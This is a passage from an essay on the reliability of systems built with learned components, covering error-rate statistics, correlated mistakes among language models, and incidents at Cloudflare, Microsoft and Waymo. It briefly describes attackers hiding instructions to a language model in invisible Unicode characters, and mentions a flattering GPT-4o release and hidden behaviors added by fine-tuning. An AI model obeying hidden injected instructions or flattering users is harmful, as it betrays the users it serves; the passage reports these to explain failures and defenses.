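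Neurons are more promising when the fault is in the weights, as it was in the flattering version of GPT-4o. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that training had added. However, neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained to do so. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate unexpected behavior before it causes trouble. That is harder than describing neurons on ordinary text. When Claude Mythos 5 showed biased reasoning in a cybersecurity incident, Anthropic couldn't trace it to a single cause in training, and its audits before release had not revealed a problem so severe.

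Operators can often stop a failure without explaining it, as OpenAI did when it restored the earlier version of GPT-4o. To stop a failure early, they still have to notice it, and neither neuron study tested whether labeled neurons could alert an operator to a fault in a running service.

Large conventional systems can be just as hard for their operators to understand, as NATS's engineers found. The bug that deleted the model's reasoning in Claude Code came from an interaction between ordinary code in a few systems, and expert reviewers missed it when they read the change.

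Unlike the operators of a nuclear plant, engineers can also rerun a network on the same input, record every number it calculates, and switch off any neuron to see what happens. But rerunning is reliable only if they have saved the input and can reproduce the conditions. If a bad reply appears in eight of every 1,000 attempts, as "New York City" did, there is about a 45 percent chance (0.992¹⁰⁰) that it never appears in 100 independent attempts. Engineers would need about 370 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Saving inputs also conflicts with the kind of privacy rules that slowed Anthropic's investigation.

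Language models can now do some of the diagnosis. After the Claude Code incident, Anthropic gave two models the code changes that had introduced the bug, along with the related code. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 didn't. This was easier than diagnosing a live fault, because engineers had already picked out the relevant changes. Still, the result suggests that the time needed to locate faults in conventional code, including the code around a neural network, may fall quickly.

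### Hidden mechanisms and hidden interactions

A neural network's opacity usually hides only its mechanism. Hidden interactions, where people don't know that one part is affecting another, matter more for Perrow's theory. The mechanism of an ACAS Xu network is opaque, but engineers know exactly which five quantities go in and which advisories can come out. When varying batch sizes changed models' answers, the interaction was hidden instead. Many engineers had the wrong explanation for the changes, even though anyone could read the open-source programs that ran the models and follow each addition.

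Labels on neurons make the inside of a learned component less opaque. To see how components interact, engineers need records of what each one received, sent and shared with others. They can keep such records whether or not a component is learned.

Both kinds occur together when a long prompt has several authors and their texts interact inside the network. Engineers can tell from records which texts went in, but not which of them changed the answer. Engineers at xAI and Anthropic worked this out by experiment, without looking at neurons. Removing each line of a 40-line prompt in turn takes 40 trials. But if either of two lines is enough to cause the fault, removing only one changes nothing, and engineers may have to try removing each of the 780 pairs.

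## Whether measured error rates make learned components predictable

Engineers can sometimes plan for failures they can't explain if they know how often to expect them. A fire insurer doesn't know which houses will burn next year, but it can estimate how many will and set its prices accordingly. By the same reasoning, it may not matter much that a neural network has no readable rules. The argument has four premises:

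1. Testers can estimate any component's error rate from a random sample of cases, without knowing how the component works.
2. Learned components tolerate noisy or incomplete inputs, so their performance declines gradually as conditions get worse.
3. Average performance improves along a smooth curve as developers add data, parameters and computing power, so they can forecast roughly how good the next model will be.
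4. Components that make different mistakes can outvote one another, so a system can be much more reliable than its parts.

Hand-written rules look worse by comparison because they can fail completely on a case their programmers didn't foresee. NATS's software stopped when it received one unusual flight plan, whereas a language model would probably have produced some answer and continued to the next plan.

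Gradual decline and smooth improvement mainly describe average performance. A network's answer can switch abruptly even though its output scores change continuously, and a new model can perform better overall than its predecessor while failing cases that the old one handled. The argument therefore depends mostly on how well engineers can measure errors and how well redundancy cancels them.

### How many trials a low error rate takes

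Ordinary error rates are easy to measure. If a component is wrong in 1 percent of cases, a random sample of 10,000 will usually give a figure between 0.8 and 1.2 percent. Rare failures take far more work. If a component fails with probability *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a component fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*. Testers who see no failures in *n* trials can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. To show at that confidence level that the rate is below one in a million, they need about three million trials without a failure. If they see one failure, they need about 4.7 million trials.

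The trials used to measure an error rate must be independent, so a thousand rewordings of one customer's complaint don't count as a thousand trials. The trials must also have the same mix of cases that the component will handle in use.

Conventional software has the same problem. Civil aviation has a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this target is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system that fails once in a billion 10-hour missions. Testers would wait over 1.1 million years,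 on average, to see one failure on a single unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units running at once.

Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't avoid the problem, because the common ones appear first and the rarer ones take longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment on a small program and estimated that finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini add that if engineers know only that a program has run for some time without failing, they can give it only an even chance of running that long again without a failure.

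A good record doesn't show how far a single failure will spread, as the flight-plan failure illustrates. Before it, NATS had processed more than 15 million plans without a double shutdown. By the rule of three, that record would have supported a failure rate below one in 5 million plans, which may well have been right.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software that judges the answers is correct. A learned driving network, for example, can cover millions of simulated miles, but those miles are good evidence only if simulated pedestrians affect the network as real ones do.

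### Conformal prediction

A method called conformal prediction uses past errors to derive a guarantee about new answers. Suppose a clinic uses a network to classify photos of the retina, and has 99 photos with known diagnoses that were not in the network's training data.

1. For each photo, the clinic calculates an error score, such as 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true diagnosis.
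2. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest, which might be 0.7.
3. For a new photo, it lists every diagnosis whose score would be 0.7 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.3.

The list will include the true diagnosis at least 90 percent of the time. The new photo's score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100 scores, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90. In general, with *n* known cases and an allowed error rate of *α*, the clinic uses the score whose position in the ranking is

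(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up

This works for any network, however opaque or inaccurate, although a poor network produces longer lists.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the known cases and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new camera can break this assumption, and so can a feedback loop in which the network's answers change which patients the clinic photographs next.

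The guarantee is also an average over all photos. If nine-tenths of the photos are of a familiar type and the lists are right for 95 percent of them, the lists could be right for only 45 percent of the rest and the overall figure would still be 90 percent. The guarantee does not cover combinations of networks either. Two networks whose lists are each right 90 percent of the time might both miss the diagnosis on the same photos.

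### Independently written programs that fail together

Redundancy would greatly reduce errors if components failed independently. If three components were each wrong in 1 percent of cases, a majority of them would then be wrong in only about 0.03 percent. In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to achieve this by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the majority output, a method called N-version programming.

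Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at universities in Virginia and California each write a program that reads radar data and determines whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another and required each program to pass 200 random tests, then ran all 27 programs on a million more. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 127 expected if failures were independent. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

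The programs often shared mistakes even though the programmers had worked separately. Four programmers mistakenly compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results when the computer rounds the numbers. Programs can also fail together because some inputs are harder than others, as Littlewood and Strigini describe. If one program fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so another program is more likely to fail on it too.

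Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. One very bad program accounts for about three-quarters of the expected number, which makes the excess look smaller than it was among the students. Within each programming language, shared failures were between 17 and 155 times the expected number. Many of the programs drew a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

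Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million tests for single programs to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. But over half of the single-program average came from the one bad program, which the other two in its group usually outvoted. If the programs had failed independently, the groups of three would have averaged about 0.3 failures per million tests.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and 12 models. Groups of three programs achieved 43 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30 percent when the same model wrote all three.

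The programs in these experiments are conventional software, whether people or language models wrote them. The experiments show that shared mistakes are an old problem, and that having language models write the code doesn't solve it.

### Mistakes that language models share

Language models also make the same mistakes when they answer questions directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two good models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks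 wrong.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same items. For *k* models with average correlation *ρ*, the number of independent votes they are worth is about

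*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Kohli's nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model and 67.5 percent for the average model. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the counted errors are matters of opinion.

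Voting did no better on legal questions, which have clearer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

Giving one model several different instructions doesn't seem to solve this either. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes a failed effort to make a model's errors differ by varying its reasoning strategy between attempts at competition math problems.

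*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), however, reports that errors in committees of different models were weakly enough correlated for voting to help. How well voting works also depends on the type of question. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that wrong answers to open-ended problems may scatter. If four of ten models give the right number and the other six each give a different wrong one, the right number wins with only four votes. Multiple-choice questions offer few wrong answers, so mistakes are more likely to coincide.

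### What correlation does to a vote of three

Suppose three models are each wrong in 10 percent of cases, and a majority decides. If *e* is the error rate and *ρ* the correlation, the chance that a given pair are both wrong is

*e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*)

With no correlation, this is 1 percent. With Kohli's average of 0.39, it is 4.5 percent.

How often the majority is wrong also depends on how often all three models are wrong together, which the correlation between pairs doesn't determine. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model in which each case has its own level of difficulty and the votes on that case are otherwise independent. The beta-binomial gives the results below. The three middle rows use the lowest, average and highest correlations between pairs of models in Kohli's panel.

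| Correlation between errors | Majority wrong | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.16 | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| 0.39 | 8.1% | 2.7% |
| 0.60 | 9.3% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

At the average correlation, voting removes about a fifth of the errors, compared with nearly three-quarters if the models' errors were independent. All three models are wrong together 27 times as often as they would be under independence, and checking for disagreement would not catch these unanimous errors.

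The same correlation is compatible with other patterns of failure. If two models never failed without the third, the majority would be wrong in 4.5 percent of cases. If all three never failed at once, it would be wrong in 13.5 percent, which is worse than a single model. Even if engineers know each model's error rate and how often each pair fails together, they can't be sure that voting will help until they test all three together.

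### Forecasting which cases will fail

Someone who uses a component also wants to know when to trust it. In 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models of the time could do hard tasks and still fail at easy ones, contrary to what people tend to assume about machines. Larger and more heavily trained models got more questions right, but they still made mistakes on questions that people found easy. They also declined to answer less often, and in some of those cases they gave a wrong answer instead.

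Those models are now obsolete. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, examined 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents, using tools to answer research questions or handle requests from airline customers. Each agent attempted every task five times. If *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the consistency for that task is

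(2*p* − 1)²

This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in consistency. Suppose one always completes the same 80 of 100 tasks, while the other has an 80 percent chance of completing any task on each attempt. The first agent's consistency score is 1, and its users can learn which tasks to give to someone else. The second agent's score is 0.36, and it has only a 33 percent chance of completing a given task five times in a row.

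Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency was low for all the models. Overall reliability, as they measured it, had improved only slightly over the 24 months, although accuracy had risen considerably. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on the research questions. The customer-service test had only 26 tasks, because the researchers left out those with known errors. The results might also differ with different software around the models.

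Most agents lost little accuracy when the researchers made tools time out or return errors, which supports the premise that learned components tolerate disruption. But rewording the instructions hurt many agents' performance more than these faults did.

The researchers also had the agents rate their own confidence. Recent models were better calibrated, meaning they succeeded about 80 percent of the time when they reported 80 percent confidence. But an agent that reports 80 percent confidence on every task can be perfectly calibrated without indicating which tasks it will fail. The agents had become better at telling their successes from their failures on the customer-service tasks but not on the research questions, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

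Agreement among a model's repeated answers is only a rough guide to whether they are correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed results from 53 participants in a computer science course, who collected 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions. Questions with more agreement were more likely to have a correct majority answer, but the relationship was weak. On very hard science questions, at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77 percent of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and got only about half of these questions right. A smaller check on newer Claude models also found wrong answers given consistently, some of them the same as GPT's.

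Even a weak forecast can be useful, since a company can send the least certain cases to a person. With conventional software, though, engineers can often predict failures more accurately. Once NATS's engineers had found the combination of attributes that stopped their system, they could tell which future flight plans would cause the same failure.

### When the rate is enough

Components can have predictable error rates and still fail together in ways nobody can predict. Suppose a detector misses 1 percent of fires and a backup also misses 1 percent. The share of fires that both miss could be anywhere from zero to 1 percent, and would be 0.01 percent if their failures were independent. Engineers would need about 300 trials of each detector to show that it misses less than 1 percent of fires. Without assuming independence, they would need about 30,000 trials of the two together to show that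 fewer than one in 10,000 fires gets past both.

The individual rate is most useful when errors are numerous, small and independent. If a model sorts a million complaints and gets 1 percent wrong, the company should expect about 10,000 mistakes, and the total will typically vary by only about 100. The company can hire enough staff to correct them. But a correlation of *ρ* between errors multiplies the variance of the total by

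1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*

where *N* is the number of complaints. Even a correlation of 0.001 raises the typical variation from 100 to about 3,100. A new phrase that many customers start using, or an update that changes how the model reads their complaints, could easily produce a correlation that small.

The harm from each error matters too. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Suppose one agent makes a $5 mistake in one of every 100 refunds, and another destroys $500,000 worth of records once in 10 million refunds. Each agent's errors cost an average of 5 cents per refund. A week of testing would reveal the small mistakes, but testers would need 30 million trials without a catastrophe to show that it happens less than once in 10 million refunds.

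Defenders of the statistical argument can reply that engineers should test the complete system, so that the measured error rate includes every interaction that occurs during testing. This works well for common interactions, and equally well for learned and conventional components. For rare interactions, engineers need enough trials to observe them before the system changes. Once they retrain a model, rewrite a prompt or replace a neighboring program, their earlier trials were on a different system. They can still use some of those results if they can show that the change affects only part of the system, but this is usually harder for a retrained network than for an edited line of code.

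## Failure records of deployed systems

Some rare interactions appear only after a system is in use, so records of real failures are another source of evidence. They show which parts failed and how people found out, but they don't provide a comparison of learned and conventional components doing the same job.

### Outages in a Google pipeline

In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) drew on almost 15 years of experience to study outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. A pipeline is a chain of programs that collects data, trains a model on it and delivers the model's predictions. They classified each outage by whether it was specific to machine learning and whether it came from distributing the work across many machines. Most were not specific to machine learning and had more to do with distributing the work.

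In *Demystifying ML in Production*, a Google colleague, McGlohon (2021), gives the shares of outages as 30 percent "inherent to ML" and 40 percent "inherent to distributed systems." Her summary omits the number of outages and the overlap between the two groups. Depending on the overlap, between 30 and 60 percent of the outages belonged to neither group. She lists unexpected interactions between systems among the usual causes, along with overloaded servers and poorly checked releases, but doesn't give a separate share for interactions.

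In *SRE for ML*, Underwood (2021) calls a machine-learning platform "(Almost) Just another distributed system." He adds that when a stable model's quality drops, the cause is often a stalled pipeline, a shortage of computing resources or a wrong setting.

But a fault in conventional code can still result from using machine learning. Google built part of the pipeline only to train models and keep them up to date. McGlohon explains that such pipelines may share data and depend on one another, and her diagrams include a feedback loop from a model's predictions to its later training data. Perrow lists all of these as marks of a complex system. A company that used hand-written rules would have no training stage to fail, though it would probably still need many machines to collect data and apply the rules.

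### Incidents in Microsoft's AI services

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared Microsoft's generative AI services with its other cloud services in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*. They collected hundreds of thousands of incidents from the AI services between June 2020 and February 2024, and the same number from the other services.

| | Generative AI services | Other services |
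|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people detected before monitoring software did | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that monitors reported | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate, in undisclosed units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Engineers took about 72 percent longer to bring AI incidents under control than other incidents. The difference held at every level of severity, and both for incidents that people detected and for those that automated monitors detected.

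These differences fit the argument that failures of learned components are harder to see. Underwood (2021) also notes in *ML Outage Fable* that model quality is hard to monitor, so many incidents are first discovered in public. However, 45.9 percent of Microsoft's generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from ones designed for other services. New conventional services might have similar trouble detecting failures. Chen and colleagues don't compare AI services with conventional services of the same age, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to learning rather than to the services being new.

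The researchers also examined a smaller set of severe incidents in detail. They attributed 27.2 percent to infrastructure, 24.5 percent to configuration, 21.5 percent to code bugs, 14.1 percent to customer misuse and 12.7 percent to operator error. None of these categories is a fault in a trained model, although in 14.5 percent of the incidents the service returned invalid output or its content filter malfunctioned. Gibberish from a model, for example, could come from a worn-out chip, a wrong setting, a code bug or a badly written request, which made diagnosis harder.

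Two of the narrower categories come closest to interaction failures. Bugs that spanned several systems caused 6.3 percent of the severe incidents, and configuration updates that created conflicts, often between components, caused 6.4 percent. Together they account for about 13 percent, less than the 20 percent that Tang and colleagues found among public cloud incidents. But the two studies defined their categories differently, so the gap doesn't show that AI services have fewer interaction failures.

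A language model could read some Unicode characters that didn't appear on screen because the font couldn't display them, so an attacker could use them to hide instructions in a user's request. The font and the model each worked normally, and a conventional program that only displayed or stored the text would not have followed the instructions. Microsoft's engineers fixed this with a few lines of conventional code that delete these characters.

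### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and protects them from attacks. Its network includes a machine-learning model that scores each request on whether it seems to come from a bot. The model's inputs, called features, are listed in a file that Cloudflare rebuilds every five minutes. On November 18, 2025, this file caused the company's worst outage since 2019. Cloudflare (2025) describes four steps:

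1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database so that users could see details of its underlying tables as well as the main ones.
2. The query that built the feature file didn't specify which set of tables it wanted, so it began to return duplicate features.
3. Cloudflare's software sent the enlarged file to machines across the whole network, as it did with every new version.
4. The program that routed traffic had reserved memory for 200 features, far more than the 60 or so in use. The new file exceeded this limit, and the program crashed because its code didn't handle the resulting error.

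(Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, although going from about 60 features to more than 200 would more than triple it.)

The company was moving customers to a new version of the routing program, and only the new version crashed. The old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers with rules to block bots would have turned away many real visitors without seeing an error message.

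An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, within minutes of the first customer errors, but the engineers took about two more hours to become confident that the file was the trigger. The permission change had reached only part of the database, so each new file could be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on separate infrastructure, also went down by coincidence. The engineers sent out a good file at 14:30, and a backlog of login attempts then overloaded the customer dashboard. All services were back to normal at 17:06.

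This was an interaction accident among conventional software components. The permission change did what the engineers intended, and the memory limit was a sensible precaution until a bad file exceeded it and caused an error the code couldn't handle. The bot-detection model's weights played no part. A program using hand-written rules would have crashed in the same way if it had read the same file under the same limit.

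The model gave Cloudflare a reason to have a feature file, but the tight coupling came from sending that file everywhere within minutes, which Cloudflare did because attackers change tactics quickly. A filter with hand-written rules would also need frequent updates. So nearly all the complexity in this case came from conventional code, even though a report might list the outage as one of an AI system.

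### Waymo's crash record

Waymo runs driverless taxis that combine neural networks with conventional software, sensors, maps and remote staff. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent below the rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate of crashes with serious injuries was 95 percent lower. The table shows the reduction in injury crashes by crash type.

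| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers over the same distance | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |

This is the company's own analysis, though it uses public crash reports and peer-reviewed methods. The human rate is adjusted for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74 percent. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety looked at about 50 million earlier Waymo miles. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the study found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers across four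 cities, but a higher rate than for human drivers in Austin.

These figures compare driverless cars with human drivers. Nobody operates a similar fleet on hand-written rules alone, so we can't use the figures to determine whether learned components make a driverless car safer or more dangerous than conventional ones would.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a power substation cut electricity to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but so many requests for confirmation came at once that they created a backlog (Waymo, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, 2025). The company had introduced these checks early on, when its fleet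 was smaller.

A modest rise in requests can cause long delays once staff reach their limit. Suppose 20 workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can handle 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, cars rarely wait long. At 50 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour it contains 300 requests, and the next car waits seven and a half minutes.

Waymo (2026) says in a filing to California's utilities regulator that its cars had little trouble for the first few hours. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96 percent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

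*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One Waymo blocked traffic as firefighters arrived at the burning substation. Another held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides.

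This is close to what Perrow described. Asking for help when uncertain is a good rule for one car, and a shared team of remote workers is an efficient way to provide that help. But the team was a common-mode connection between the cars, and the power cut made many of them need it at once. Waiting cars then added to the congestion, which can cause more stops.

A learned component may have caused the cars' uncertainty about the dark traffic lights, but Waymo doesn't say which part of its software triggers requests to staff. A hand-written detector could also have produced uncertain readings, and its requests would have gone to the same team. Most of the complexity came from how Waymo connected its cars to its staff.

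Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights and a way to mark an area as blacked out. Cars in a marked area no longer need to ask for confirmation at dark lights, a company director told city leaders, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should prevent another such backlog, but it creates another common-mode connection, because a mistaken blackout message could affect every car in the area.

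### Closed freeway lanes

On May 18, 2026, some Waymo cars drove into active freeway construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that cars had passed ramp closure signs. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the company updated its software during a six-week recall and prepared to return to Bay Area freeways at the end of July.

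The problem returned in the autumn. Recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In the same week, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Starting November 11, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, its second such halt in California in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

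Waymo has since recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. As of November 30, it had no permanent fix and was keeping the cars off freeways.

A second recall concerned intersections where a person directs traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software on November 6. Federal investigators are also examining whether a 2025 update failed to stop the cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the known violations came after that 2025 update.

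These repairs contrast with the single line of code that would have saved the Mars Polar Lander. If a network misreads one closed lane, training it on that scene may not teach it to recognize a closure with different signs and cones. We would expect these repeated failures if a learned component were responsible. But the public accounts don't identify the faulty component, and an outdated map or an incomplete hand-written rule could produce the same pattern. Closures also vary so much that any kind of software might mishandle them.

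Driving into a closed lane seems closer to a component failure than the power-cut stalls do, because the car made a mistake that any observer could identify. Several cars making the same mistake could be a common-mode failure, since they run similar software, but that doesn't require a chain of unexpected interactions between different parts.

### Why a low crash rate can hide these failures

Waymo's crash rate hardly reflects either problem. A car that stalls in front of an ambulance without crashing isn't counted, even if the delay harms a patient. The human benchmark covers surface streets but not freeways, so the 82 percent figure is little evidence about how the cars handle closed freeway lanes.

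An average over 271 million miles would also barely change after one bad evening. At Waymo's reported rates, its cars had about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 expected of human drivers. If the power cut had caused another 20, the reduction would have fallen only from 82 to 80 percent, though 20 injury crashes in one evening would be a disaster for the city.

The two kinds of evidence are therefore compatible. Waymo's cars may avoid most of the ordinary mistakes that people make at intersections, which would account for much of the reduction, and still fail together when many of them meet the same unfamiliar conditions. Human drivers also get confused in a blackout, but each decides what to do individually, while the cars wait for answers from the same office.

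### What the records leave out

A share of failures is hard to interpret without a measure of use, such as the number of requests or miles. Suppose a conventional service has 10 failures per million requests, two of them interaction failures, while an AI service has 100 per million, six of them interaction failures. Interaction failures make up 20 percent of the first service's failures and only 6 percent of the second's, but the second service has three times as many of them per request. Microsoft withheld the actual number of incidents from its study, and the closed-lane reports don't include how many closures Waymo's cars handled correctly.

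The systems also differ in purpose and age. A language model may take longer to repair than a storage service because judging a written answer is harder than checking a file. The number of AI incidents at Microsoft rose nearly tenfold after GPT-4 arrived in March 2023, as millions of people began using the services, so the count reflects growth in use as well as reliability.

Reporting can distort the figures in either direction. Waymo has to report even minor contact between vehicles, while many human drivers don't report their crashes. During the power cut, Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers moved one of its cars, but the city had documented at least four. The city thinks even its own count is too low because its staff were busy with the emergency.

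The categories are poorly suited to Perrow's question. Chen and colleagues gave each incident the category that seemed most prominent, but an interaction accident has several causes by definition. The Cloudflare outage, for example, required both a permission change (configuration) and an unhandled error (a code bug), but their method would record only one of them.

San Francisco has asked the regulator to release data on the number, length and location of Waymo's stops, which the company usually treats as confidential. If the records also included the time of each request for help and each reply, investigators could tell which cars were waiting for remote staff and which were merely stuck in traffic.
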